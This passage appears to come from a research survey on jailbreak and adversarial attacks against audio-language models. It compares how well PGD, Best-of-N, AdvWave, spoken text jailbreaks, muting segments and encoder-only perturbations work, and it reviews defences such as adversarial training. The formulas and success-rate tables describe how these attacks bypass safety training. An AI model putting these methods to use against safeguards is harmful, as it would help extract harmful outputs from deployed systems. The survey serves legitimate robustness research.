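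The attack behind the 86% figure may alter much more than a quarter of the recording, because TAGO reselects tokens at every step and the stretches of sound that feed them can overlap. The last column supports this reading. Erasing most of a finished perturbation made the attack fail on both Qwen models. On LLaMA-Omni, it left a success rate of 51%, barely above the 49% for unaltered recordings.

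So the updates have considerable redundancy in time, because most stretches of sound contribute little to any one step. This differs from averaging within a token. TAGO keeps or drops all the samples that feed a token together, so it can't show whether changes to those samples cancel. It also doesn't show that audio differs from images, because Fang and colleagues attacked no images, and the gradient of an image attack could be just as concentrated in a few patches.

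### Changing the number of tokens

To test directly whether compression in time protects speech encoders, researchers would train the same encoder at several token rates and attack each version in the same way. If it does, PGD should require larger perturbations to succeed as the token rate falls. Showing that random noise has less effect at lower token rates would not be enough to support the claim.

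The results of Fang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between two models that compress sound by different amounts. Before its transformer layers, Qwen3-Omni has 60 positions for the average recording and Qwen2.5-Omni has 229, so Qwen3-Omni compresses the sound almost four times as much at this point. Yet TAGO with all tokens succeeded more often on Qwen3-Omni (87%) than on Qwen2.5-Omni (65%). On 200 requests from HarmBench, the rates were 76.5% and 62.5%. An earlier attack that also alters the whole recording succeeded less often on Qwen3-Omni (42%) than on Qwen2.5-Omni (49%). There is no sign in these results that coarser tokens protect a model, but the models also have different encoders, sizes and training, so none of the gaps isolates the effect of the token rate.

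*Stride-k Subsampling* varies the token rate within one model, but it measures recognition errors and includes no attacks. It keeps every second, third or fourth position of Whisper's encoder without retraining. When the largest Whisper model kept every fourth position of the encoder's output, its word error rate rose from 4.3% to 5.5% on clean read speech and from 11.7% to 16.3% on harder recordings that volunteers made in varied conditions. An encoder trained with more pooling might behave differently, because pooling averages positions instead of dropping them.

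Work on pictures has gone further. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, tested LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL with software that discards the image tokens it ranks as least important. They asked the models questions about pictures with added random noise. The fewer tokens the software kept, the more the noise reduced the models' performance.

The main cause was noise changing the ranking, which made the software discard tokens the model needed. When the researchers made the software keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean image, performance recovered almost completely. They then designed an attack on the ranking. Their measure of the extra damage under compression averaged 47.6% for this attack, compared with 2.4% for attacks that ignore the ranking.

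*Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) cites attacks that exploit token selection, but also a defence that uses it to remove image tokens inconsistent with the rest of the visual content. Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder uses fixed pooling, so it has no token ranking for an attacker to manipulate, and the weakness found in these vision-language models doesn't carry over to it.

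## Whether training on noisy speech protects speech encoders

Developers train speech encoders on huge collections of imperfect recordings, so the encoders may have learned to ignore small disturbances, including those an attacker adds. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits the size and variety of Whisper's training data for its robustness to background noise, accents and speaking styles. Whisper could have this robustness and still be vulnerable to attacks.

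Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio. They kept the variety in sound quality because they expected it to make the model more robust. They saw no such benefit in poor transcripts, so they filtered many of them out, including those generated by other speech recognisers. They added no artificial noise to the first models' training audio, relying on the variety already in the collection.

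### Average noise and worst-case noise

Training on noisy speech lowers the average error over the disturbances that occur in recordings. An attacker looks for the worst disturbance within a budget. With $f$ as the recogniser, $y$ the correct transcript, $n$ ordinary noise and $r$ a limit on the perturbation's total size, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+n),\,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

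The first can be low while the second is high. Suppose a recogniser fails only when a disturbance has a component of at least $c$ along one direction in the space of all recordings. The attacker needs a perturbation of length $c$. By the $\sqrt{d}$ ratio given earlier, only about 1/400 of the length of random noise falls along that direction in a ten-second recording. Noise with ten times the length of the attacker's perturbation would typically have a component of $c/40$, so a failure would require a component 40 standard deviations from the mean. No collection of recordings would include such a case, so training would never correct the weakness.

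Noise training could still help against attacks. In the linear model discussed earlier, white noise and the worst perturbation of limited power both move the score in proportion to $\|w\|_2$, the length of the weight vector, so training that halves the effect of white noise would also halve the effect of the attack. But the noise in internet recordings is mostly traffic, music and other voices, and a network can become insensitive to those while remaining sensitive to perturbations in other directions.

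### Whisper under attack

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested Whisper against both kinds of noise. They used PGD to cause transcription errors of any kind in 75 recordings of read speech, and tested the models with white noise as loud as the speech. Their baseline was a transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The table gives word error rates.

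| Model | Parameters | Unaltered | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and accuracy. Whisper small made far fewer errors under white noise but almost as many under attack. The English-only Whisper of the same size did somewhat better under attack, with 53.9% at 40 dB. On the largest model, a perturbation at 40 dB did slightly more damage than white noise with 10,000 times its power.

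Larger Whisper models did better against both noise and attacks, even though all the multilingual ones were trained on the same data. So size seems to help with both, while the training data helped mainly with noise. Some of the improvement under attack may arise because PGD, which took 200 steps on every model, works less well on larger ones. Olivier and Raj (2022) point out in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* that depth can make gradients less useful to an attacker.

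Whisper was more robust when the attacker wanted a particular sentence. Olivier and Raj tried to alter 17 recordings so that each model would transcribe them as a command to open a website. They succeeded with all 17 on the SpeechBrain model, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 37 dB. On Whisper large they succeeded with 14, at 26.6 dB, where the perturbations were more than three times as large in amplitude relative to the speech. Targeted attacks on the three largest multilingual models needed ratios of 27 to 32 dB, below the paper's headline range of 35 to 45 dB.

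This is the study's best evidence that Whisper's training gives some protection, but noisy audio doesn't explain that protection well. The English-only models were trained on 438,000 hours of the same kind of audio, yet the perturbations that fooled them averaged 39 to 41 dB, quieter than those that fooled the SpeechBrain model. Olivier and Raj suggest that the protection may come from multilingual training.

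Olivier and Raj's other paper also shows that this kind of resistance depends little on noisy training data. They attacked a recurrent network trained only on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and succeeded on 66% of recordings with perturbations averaging 14 dB. By that measure, the network was harder to steer toward a chosen sentence than Whisper large, although the target sentences were different. But recurrent networks were easier to attack than transformers when any transcription error counted as a success.

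Some of Whisper's resistance may also come from its decoder, the part that writes the transcript. Olivier and Raj found the first word fragment of the output particularly hard to change and had to give it extra weight in the loss. An audio-language model built on Whisper keeps the encoder but replaces the decoder with a language model, so it wouldn't have that resistance.

The amount of training speech in a language may matter more. Olivier and Raj made Whisper medium misidentify the language of a recording, using perturbations at 45 dB and only 30 steps of PGD. Word error rates rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data, and by 16 to 60 percentage points for the best-represented languages. These results fit the idea that more data gives some protection, but they don't separate the effects of noisy and clean data.

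Tolerance of random noise can help indirectly, by making a model a good candidate for randomised smoothing, a defence that requires adding noise to every recording to drown out a perturbation. Olivier and Raj briefly tried this defence on Whisper base. Under attack at 40 dB, it cut the word error rate from 80.4% to 21.4%, but on unaltered recordings it raised the rate from 3.4% to 9.6%, a considerable loss of accuracy for a speech recogniser.

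### Whether the encoder filters out other sounds

Krishnan and colleagues suggested that the speech encoder damps perturbations, but they didn't test this, and the paper they cite for it offers little support. That paper, *Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023), found that Whisper's encoder keeps a lot of information about background sound.

Researchers froze Whisper's weights, gave it recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound and trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors to identify the sound. The classifiers did better with Whisper than with the other speech recognisers tested, and Whisper's deeper layers kept information about the sounds that the other models' deeper layers lost. A classifier that used only Whisper's last layer was right 87.0% of the time, close to the 88.8% of a network designed for recognising sounds, so the encoder had not discarded everything except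 speech.

Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper first encodes the type of noise and then uses that information to transcribe the speech. To check this, they mixed each kind of sound with speech and measured how much Whisper's errors increased. The increase was generally smaller for sounds that could be identified well from Whisper's vectors, and large for sounds that couldn't be identified. An optimised perturbation is unlikely to resemble any familiar kind of sound, so if Gong and colleagues are right, there is little reason to expect Whisper to transcribe speech well when one is added. However, they didn't test any attacks.

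Their result doesn't rule out damping, because an encoder could weaken a disturbance considerably and still leave enough of it for a classifier to identify the kind of sound. The layer measurements by Zhang, Mi and colleagues fit damping somewhat better, since their perturbation changed the output of Whisper's last layer much less than that of HuBERT's. But it still badly corrupted Whisper's transcripts. Olivier and Raj also raised Whisper large's word error rate to 38.8% while changing no sample by more than 0.0015. That limit is close to the 0.001 used in the tests by Krishnan and colleagues, if both used the same scale. Any damping at that level was far from complete, though causing an arbitrary error is much easier than causing a jailbreak.

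Krishnan and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with their own explanation. They compared the language model's last-layer vectors when it received no attack, the altered sound alone, the text suffix alone, or both. The altered sound consistently moved the vectors farther from their normal position than the suffix did, which they found surprising because the sound alone was the weaker attack. The perturbation may get through the encoder but push the language model in a direction that rarely leads to compliance.

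The distances may not be reliable, though. Krishnan and colleagues describe them as distances between clusters in their t-SNE plots, which reduce the vectors to two dimensions and can distort the gaps between clusters. The distances also do not show how far the perturbation would have moved the vectors with a different encoder. The perturbation could have lost most of its strength in the encoder and still have had a larger effect than a short suffix.

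### One ordinary alteration at a time

Hughes and colleagues tested single alterations before trying random combinations. They had a synthetic voice read the 159 harmful requests, and changed the speed, pitch or volume, added echo, noise, music or background speech, or used a different accent or tone of voice. They tried a wide range of settings, varying the speed, for example, from a quarter to four times the original. No single alteration raised the success rate by more than about 5 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have covered such alterations well.

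This shows robustness to ordinary disturbances, but the encoder may not be responsible for it. If the encoder removed all the noise, the language model would receive the request intact and could then refuse it as usual. The attack would also fail with an encoder that handled noise badly, because the request would become unintelligible. Success did fall to nearly zero when the researchers played requests at more than three times normal speed. A small rise in success could therefore occur with either a good encoder or a poor one.

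Another test by Hughes and colleagues suggests that small changes do reach the language model. They took altered recordings that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash, sped up the original speech by 10% and applied the same alterations again. The attacks then worked about a tenth as often on repeated attempts. The language model couldn't have reacted to the difference in speed if the encoder had removed it.

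It is uncertain how far these results apply to encoders trained like Whisper's. DiVA, an open model in the same tests, uses Whisper's encoder, but the designs of GPT-4o and Gemini are not public. When the researchers changed only the voice, DiVA's success rates varied slightly more than those of the Gemini models.

### Steering a model through its encoder

If noisy training data taught an encoder to suppress perturbations, it should be hard to control the encoder's output with one. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, managed this with Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder is based on Whisper-large-v3. A synthetic voice spoke a command, and they saved the encoder's vectors for it. They then looked for one perturbation that would give almost any recording the same vectors:

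$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.02}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t(x+\delta),\,h^{*}_t\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's vector at position $t$, $h^{*}_t$ is the command's vector at the same position, and $L$ is the number of positions. The attack uses no gradients from the language model, which halved its memory use and made each step 3.7 times faster.

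Ziv and colleagues used LibriSpeech recordings to compute a perturbation for each of three commands, then added each perturbation to 1,000 new recordings from each of three collections. They counted a success only when Qwen2-Audio transcribed the command exactly, apart from variant spellings of "Qwen".

| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
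| Telephone-style speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Difficult read speech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same perturbation budget never produced any of the commands. This is a weak control, because noise would hardly ever produce a chosen sentence, even if it caused many transcription errors. The attack results are more informative. Despite Whisper's training on varied speech, the same waveform overrode the words of many speakers, including speakers and accents not used to compute it.

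However, the attack's perturbation budget was 20 times the one Krishnan and colleagues used. At the speech level assumed in the earlier worked example, the signal-to-noise ratio could be as low as 8 dB. Ziv and colleagues call the perturbation subtle, but their spectrograms don't establish what a listener would notice. The encoder could still offer some protection against much quieter perturbations. The attack also made the model transcribe a false command, which is different from making it comply with a harmful request.

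### Image encoders learned from the internet too

OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings and transcripts from the internet, much as it trained CLIP on pictures and captions. Radford and colleagues cite earlier computer vision work in which large, loosely labelled datasets made models more robust than smaller, carefully labelled ones, and they tried something similar for speech.

Training on varied internet data hasn't stopped attacks on image encoders. ImageBind and AudioCLIP both use image encoders from the CLIP family, which learned from such data, and Zhang, Jha and colleagues changed the label of every picture they tested on them with a budget of 4/255. Such data also can't explain a difference between pictures and sound when encoders for both have learned from it.

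Whisper small's results under attack were almost the same as the SpeechBrain model's, which suggests that training on noisy speech gives little protection, even though background noise is added to a waveform in the same way as an attacker's perturbation. Photographs on the internet offer less practice with this kind of noise, because they differ mostly in subject, lighting and style. Gong and colleagues also found that Whisper keeps background sounds, although it was trained to produce only words. That task requires less irrelevant detail than matching pictures to captions, which can mention anything in a picture.

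### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they are training it and teach it to respond correctly to the altered inputs. To defend against jailbreaks, they look for model weights $\theta$ that make refusal likely even under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{*}),\, y_{\text{refuse}})\big], \qquad \delta^{*} \approx \arg\min_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{agree}})$$

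The attacker's perturbation $\delta^{*}$ makes an agreeing answer as likely as possible, and the training step then makes a refusal more likely for the same altered recording.

Alexos, Peri and colleagues (*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, 2025) tried this on two audio-language models. They first trained both models on LibriSpeech and on 150 hours of harmless questions in synthetic speech. They then used four hours of harmful spoken requests, which they left unaltered for ordinary safety tuning and altered with PGD for adversarial training. The table shows how often the larger model responded safely to 66 new requests.

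| Safety training | No attack | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71.2% |

Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained model answered 47 of the 66 requests safely, compared with 32 after ordinary safety tuning. The attack's perturbations were very quiet, with signal-to-noise ratios above 50 dB. On the smaller model, adversarial training raised the safety rate under attack from 7.6% to at most 33.3%.

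The gains depended heavily on the rest of the training data. When Alexos and colleagues used only 25 hours of harmless questions during adversarial training, the larger model's safety rate under attack was 18.2%, much lower than after ordinary tuning. The true safety rates may be lower than reported, because the automatic judge flagged only 65% of the answers that people marked as unsafe.

Alexos and colleagues measured only the final answers, so the encoder itself may not have become more robust. On the larger model, ordinary safety tuning, which used no altered recordings, raised the safety rate under attack by 36 percentage points, and adversarial training raised it by another 23. Much of that improvement could have come from the language model refusing more readily. On the smaller model, ordinary tuning added only 3 points and adversarial training added up to 26 more, so the altered recordings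 clearly mattered there, but the change could still have been in the language model. The encoder had also learned speech recognition from audiobooks, so the results don't show how an encoder trained on noisier speech would have performed.

None of these studies changed the noise in the training audio while keeping everything else the same. Whisper's training data differs from the SpeechBrain model's in amount, languages and transcripts as well as noise. A controlled experiment would train three copies of the same encoder on the same speech: one with clean recordings, one with traffic, music and other voices mixed in, and one with adversarial perturbations. Researchers would then connect each encoder to the same language model, give all three systems the same safety training and attack them over a range of budgets.

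If training on ordinary noise protects encoders, attacks on the second version should need clearly larger perturbations than attacks on the first. Researchers should also measure how far random noise and optimised perturbations of equal energy move each encoder's vectors, because a change in the attack success rate alone could come from the language model. Repeating the experiment with image encoders trained on clean and grainy versions of the same pictures would show whether training on noise protects speech encoders more than image encoders.

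## Whether audio can act only through the words recognised in it

An encoder trained to transcribe speech might also limit attacks by passing on little besides words. The language model would then react only to the words, and its safety training on text would cover them. If all three premises hold, an attack through sound is a text attack delivered by voice, and adjusting the thousands of samples in a recording lets the attacker do nothing they couldn't do by typing.

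Even if audio could act only through the words recognised in it, audio attacks could still be strong, because text attacks can be very strong and an attacker can read many of them aloud. The limit would mostly restrict quiet perturbations, which would have to change the words the model recognises without changing the words a listener hears.

### Cascades and end-to-end models

The argument is strict for a cascade, where the text model reads only a transcript. If $T$ is the recogniser and $x+\delta$ the altered recording, then for every answer $y$

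$$P(y \mid x+\delta) = P\big(y \mid T(x+\delta)\big)$$

Two recordings with the same transcript therefore have the same chance of producing a harmful answer. The first two premises are true by construction. Whether the third is true still depends on how closely the transcript resembles text the model has learned to refuse.

In an end-to-end model the language model receives the encoder's vectors, so the equation need not hold. One way to test this is to compare two recordings with the same transcript. If one gets harmful answers much more often, the sound has acted through something the transcript leaves out. The test isn't perfect, because a transcript records only the recogniser's best guess. A perturbation could make a second reading more likely without changing the best guess, and the effect would then still come from words.

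The first premise is doubtful for end-to-end models. Gong and colleagues found that Whisper's encoder keeps a lot of information about background sounds. SALMONN, the model that Gupta and colleagues attacked, has a second encoder, BEATs, which labels all kinds of sounds, such as music or a hum. But an encoder can pass on this information without giving an attacker any way to use it.

### One label or a whole sentence

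An older argument for the difficulty of audio attacks also concerns words. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) built a detector for adversarial recordings that alters a recording, for instance by lowering its sampling rate and raising it again, and compares the transcripts before and after. A large difference suggests an attack, because small changes to the sound usually destroy an adversarial perturbation. The researchers then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked, looking for perturbations that would cause both versions to be transcribed as the same false phrase.

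Researchers had already broken most defences of this kind for image classifiers. Hussain and colleagues argue that speech recognisers are harder to attack in this way, because a recogniser assigns a token to every moment of the recording. If $z_{t,k}$ is the score of token $k$ at time $t$, and $y_t$ is the token the attacker wants there, the attack needs

$$z_{t,y_t}(x+\delta) > z_{t,k}(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every } k \neq y_t$$

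An attack on an image classifier needs this for only one label. The formula slightly overstates the difficulty, because recognisers such as DeepSpeech merge repeated tokens, so several sequences can spell the same phrase.

The table shows how large the perturbations against DeepSpeech became, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. The last column gives the share of recordings that still produced the exact phrase after the transformation.

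| Transformation | Average largest change | Exact phrase afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81 | 100% |
| Filtering | 92 | 72% |
| Rounding to fewer levels | 215 | 81% |
| Lower sampling rate and back | 342 | 78% |
| Speech coding based on the vocal tract | 2,167 | 73% |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 2,461 | 31% |

The sequence constraint, which requires the attacker to get a whole phrase right, did not protect the undefended recogniser. A change of about 0.0025 on a scale from −1 to 1 made it output the attacker's phrase every time. The constraint was the same in every row, while the change the attack needed varied almost thirtyfold, so the information the transformation discards evidently matters much more than the constraint. Hussain and colleagues did not also attack an image classifier, so the contrast with images rests on other people's experiments.

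The constraint mostly disappears when the attacker wants compliance instead of a transcript. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of all answers that comply with a request. The attacker wants to raise

$$P(\mathcal{U} \mid x+\delta) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{U}} P(y \mid x+\delta)$$

and no moment of the recording has to correspond to a particular word. An agreeing opening is often enough. Nor does the constraint still separate sound from pictures. Vision-language models answer in sentences too, so an attacker who wants one exact sentence has to get every token right with either kind of input.

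The sequence constraint applies again when the attacker has to plant words. A hidden jailbreak against a cascade must put whole sentences into the transcript, so the constraint matters most in cascades, where audio can act only through the words recognised in it.

### Sentences in the noise

The best evidence that attacks on end-to-end models also work through words comes from Gupta and colleagues. They optimised recordings until SALMONN-7B, with no typed prompt, became likely to produce sentences from a set of 66 derogatory ones. They then combined each recording with typed prompts, from a set of 140, that the model normally refused. During optimisation, they logged Whisper's transcript of the recording and the labels BEATs gave it.

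Whisper came to transcribe the unconstrained recordings as speech, though they did not sound like speech to people. The transcript of a spoken question about the world's highest mountain became a statement about humans and hate, and the transcript of a piece of music became first-person declarations of bigotry. Some peaks in the success rate coincided with especially unpleasant transcripts, and "Speech" eventually appeared among the top BEATs labels. The attack worked badly when it started from silence, and the transcript remained the single word "you" for all 1,000 passes.

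Gupta and colleagues conclude that the most effective perturbations embed language in the sound. Their experiment may exaggerate this, because the sound was optimised to make the model produce insults, and insulting speech is an obvious candidate. An attack with another goal might leave no such traces. Whisper also outputs words when the audio contains none, as when it transcribes silence as "you", so a readable transcript is weak evidence that SALMONN recognised the noise as speech. By the last pass, the transcript of the music was a harmless phrase about thinking, repeated, although the success rate had risen over the run.

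The same paper also contains the clearest counterexample. When the researchers limited the perturbations to make them stealthy, Whisper's transcripts and the BEATs labels all remained correct, yet the recordings still succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests. Unoptimised random noise reached 8%, so the lower end of that range is weak evidence, but the upper end is hard to explain by recognised words. At least on this model, recordings with the same transcript can have different effects, which contradicts the second premise.

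### Text jailbreaks read aloud

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, give a theoretical reason to expect text attacks to work through speech. They compare the language model's internal vectors for typed prompts with those for spoken versions of the same prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical. If the divergence between the two sets of vectors is at most $D$, then

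$$\big|P_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe answer}) - P_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe answer})\big| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

The bound is informative only when $D$ is below 2, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Developers train omni-models to represent speech and text similarly, which lowers $D$ and makes a spoken jailbreak roughly as effective as the typed version. Chen and colleagues treat the cascade as the extreme case, with $D = 0$. That holds only if speech can convey the whole prompt, and it can't convey typed layout, for example.

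They tested three text jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. PAP rephrases a request using techniques of persuasion, ReNeLLM relies heavily on formatting, and AutoDAN-Turbo is another automated method. A speech synthesiser read the prompts aloud, and an automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

| Attack | Estimated divergence | Largest gap the bound allows | Typed | Spoken |
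| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The scores stay within the bound. Chen and colleagues count AutoDAN-Turbo as a successful transfer and ReNeLLM as a failed one, but on this model their scores fell by almost the same amount when the prompts were spoken, 0.25 and 0.26. The divergence therefore explains less than counting one as a success and the other as a failure suggests.

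Across five omni-models, spoken PAP averaged 0.70, ahead of all four methods designed for audio. Two of those reached 0.62, about level with spoken AutoDAN-Turbo at 0.61, and the other two stayed below 0.25. Spoken ReNeLLM averaged 0.45. All three text attacks did better on average when typed. The exception to spoken PAP's lead was InteractiveOmni, on which it scored only 0.35, against 0.83 for the typed version and 0.69 for the best audio method. Without that model, spoken PAP would average 0.78.

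This supports the view that an attacker without gradients does better by choosing words well than by editing the sound, but it doesn't show that sound acts only through words. Three of the four audio methods also work mainly through language, by telling a story, staging a dialogue or spelling out a harmful word letter by letter. The fourth, which edits the sound and leaves the wording alone, scored 0.23, compared with 0.05 for plain spoken requests, though the share of answers without a refusal phrase was no higher. The comparison included no gradient attacks, and the bound concerns only typed and spoken versions of the same prompt, so it doesn't limit what an optimised perturbation could do.

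### Wording, sound and the number of attempts

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, appear to find the opposite. An early version of their benchmark tested 12 models on 50 harmful requests. Four attacks derived from text succeeded on 37.5% of requests on average, and four attacks they call audio-originated succeeded on 72.9%.

The audio-originated group includes AdvWave, the strongest attack in the comparison. In the version that Peng and colleagues used, GPT-4o rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud, so it is a text attack delivered by voice. Moving it to the text group changes the averages to 49.5% for text and 64.8% for audio. The remaining gap depends heavily on how many attempts each attack had.

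| Attack | What it changes | Attempts per request | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain reading) | nothing | 1 | 16.3% |
| DeepInception | wording | 1 | 21% |
| DAN | wording | 1 | 25% |
| In-context attack | wording | 3 | 10.8% |
| PAP | wording | 40 | 93.3% |
| AdvWave | wording | up to 30 | 97.3% |
| Speech-specific jailbreak | one word spelled aloud, with typed instructions | 1 | 53% |
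| Audio editing | sound | 18 | 52% |
| Best-of-N | sound | 600 | 89.3% |

Every attack allowed at least 30 attempts succeeded on about nine requests in ten, whatever it changed, and no attack allowed fewer succeeded on much more than half. On average, the two strongest wording attacks, AdvWave and PAP, needed 4 and 11 rounds, while Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues' method of randomly altering recordings, needed 37.

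Peng and colleagues also tried a version of AdvWave that uses gradients to change the sound itself. It succeeded on 88% of requests with LLaMA-Omni, 84% with Qwen2-Audio and 66% with SpeechGPT. Rewriting the words succeeded on 100%, 98% and 82% with the same models. Rewriting was again more effective, but changing the sound also worked. Best-of-N keeps the wording and still succeeded on 64% of requests with GPT-4o's audio model, which refused all of them when a synthetic voice simply read them out. Some of those successes could be luck across 600 attempts, and some could come from words that the model misrecognised.

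### Whether safety training on text covers speech

The third premise can fail even if the other two hold. The language model might recognise every word of a spoken request and still refuse it less reliably than the same words in writing. Attacking the model through sound would then be easier than attacking it through text.

In a later version of *JALMBench* with 246 requests, plain harmful requests succeeded 21.5% of the time when spoken and 17.0% when typed. The gap varies widely between models. In the earlier version, LLaMA-Omni complied with 2% of typed requests and 66% of spoken ones, whereas Qwen2-Audio complied with 0% and 4%. Both models use Whisper-large-v3 as their encoder, so the difference between them can't come from the encoder. Peng and colleagues attribute LLaMA-Omni's result to insufficient safety training on audio.

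Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), harmful questions succeeded more often when spoken to Qwen2-Audio than when typed to its underlying language model (10.06% against 2.17% on one measure, and 25.43% against 8.10% on another). Part of that gap may come from the training that turned the language model into Qwen2-Audio, which could have weakened its refusals for text as well. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares typed and spoken versions of attacks that place a request inside a narrative. Speech raised average success by about ten percentage points on OpenAI's model, with large gains for topics such as cheating and poison. For social engineering and misinformation, speech raised success on the OpenAI and Google models but not on Qwen. The paper attributes such gains to delivery as well as wording.

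If delivery matters, the same words should get different answers in different voices. On most models in *JALMBench*, male and female voices with an American accent gave nearly the same results. VITA-1.0, however, complied with 18 of 50 requests (36%) in the male voice and 30 of 50 (60%) in the female one. The results for a model that reacts only to words shouldn't differ this much, unless it understood one voice better than the other.

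A model can look safe because it recognises speech poorly. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM complied much less often with speech than with text, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak handling of audio. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests 11 models with malicious instructions played over a user's own speech, and models with stronger perception appear to be more sensitive to the hidden instructions. ReNeLLM fits this pattern too, since its prompts lost relatively little effectiveness when read aloud to Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o's audio model, the most recent and capable models that Chen and colleagues tested. To the extent that attacks work through words, better recognition makes them easier, so a low success rate on an older model may not hold for newer ones.

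### Sounds that say nothing

An attack that no spoken sentence could reproduce would be stronger evidence against the argument. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second burst of sound that makes Whisper output nothing when placed before a recording. It silenced Whisper completely on more than 97% of samples. A random burst of the same kind had no effect.

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, extended this to two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. They kept the models' weights fixed and optimised a segment $a$ that makes the end marker, which stops the output, the most likely first token for any speech $x$ that follows:

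$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\; P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid \mathrm{Enc}(a \oplus x),\ p\big)$$

Here $\oplus$ joins the two sounds and $p$ is the typed prompt. They then tested each segment on new recordings. In greedy search the model always takes the most likely next token, and in beam search it compares several candidate outputs. The table shows how often the models produced nothing.

| Length of segment | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
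| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 seconds | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

An end marker has no pronunciation, so the segment probably doesn't work by adding words. It might instead work by removing them, if it disrupts the encoder so badly that the speech after it never reaches the language model. The muting results don't show whether this happens. In a cascade, the language model would receive an empty transcript either way.

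A second kind of segment makes the model ignore the typed prompt and carry out a different task. Ma and colleagues trained it either on correct outputs for the new task or on the model's own outputs when prompted to do that task. This is weaker evidence that audio can act without recognised words, because a hidden spoken instruction might have the same effect.

Their selective attacks are stronger evidence. These segments silence the model only when the speaker has a particular attribute, such as being a woman, and leave its output unchanged for everyone else. A transcript normally doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, so the attack must rely on information outside the words. Ma and colleagues report that such attacks can be highly effective, which counts directly against the first premise for these models. But none of these segments had to overcome a refusal, so they show that sound can control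 a model without words, but not whether that control is strong enough for a jailbreak.

*SoundBreak* (2026) found something similar in models that take sound, video and text. Perturbations aimed at the audio encoder's output succeeded up to 96% of the time. Speech recognisers responded mainly to the strength of the distortion and hardly to the attack's goal. Hidden words would probably have appeared in the recognisers' transcripts. However, the perturbations also transferred poorly between encoders, so they may have carried something that only the attacked encoder could detect.

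Ordinary noise and music give less specific hints that audio can act without recognised words. Noise contains no words, yet it weakened refusals on SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, perhaps by distracting the models. Music was a better carrier than speech in JAMA, the joint attack by Krishnan and colleagues, but that alone doesn't prove the attack was wordless. Gupta and colleagues also started from music, and Whisper transcribed the result as sentences. Their perturbations had no size limit, however, while JAMA's had to stay within 0.001. Under similar limits, Gupta and colleagues saw no change in the transcripts.

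### Two routes through a picture

An attacker can write the harmful request in a picture, as Hughes and colleagues did, or alter the pixels of a picture that contains no writing. Gupta and colleagues note that jailbreaks made by altering pixels don't typically contain text, but suggest looking for hidden words in them too.

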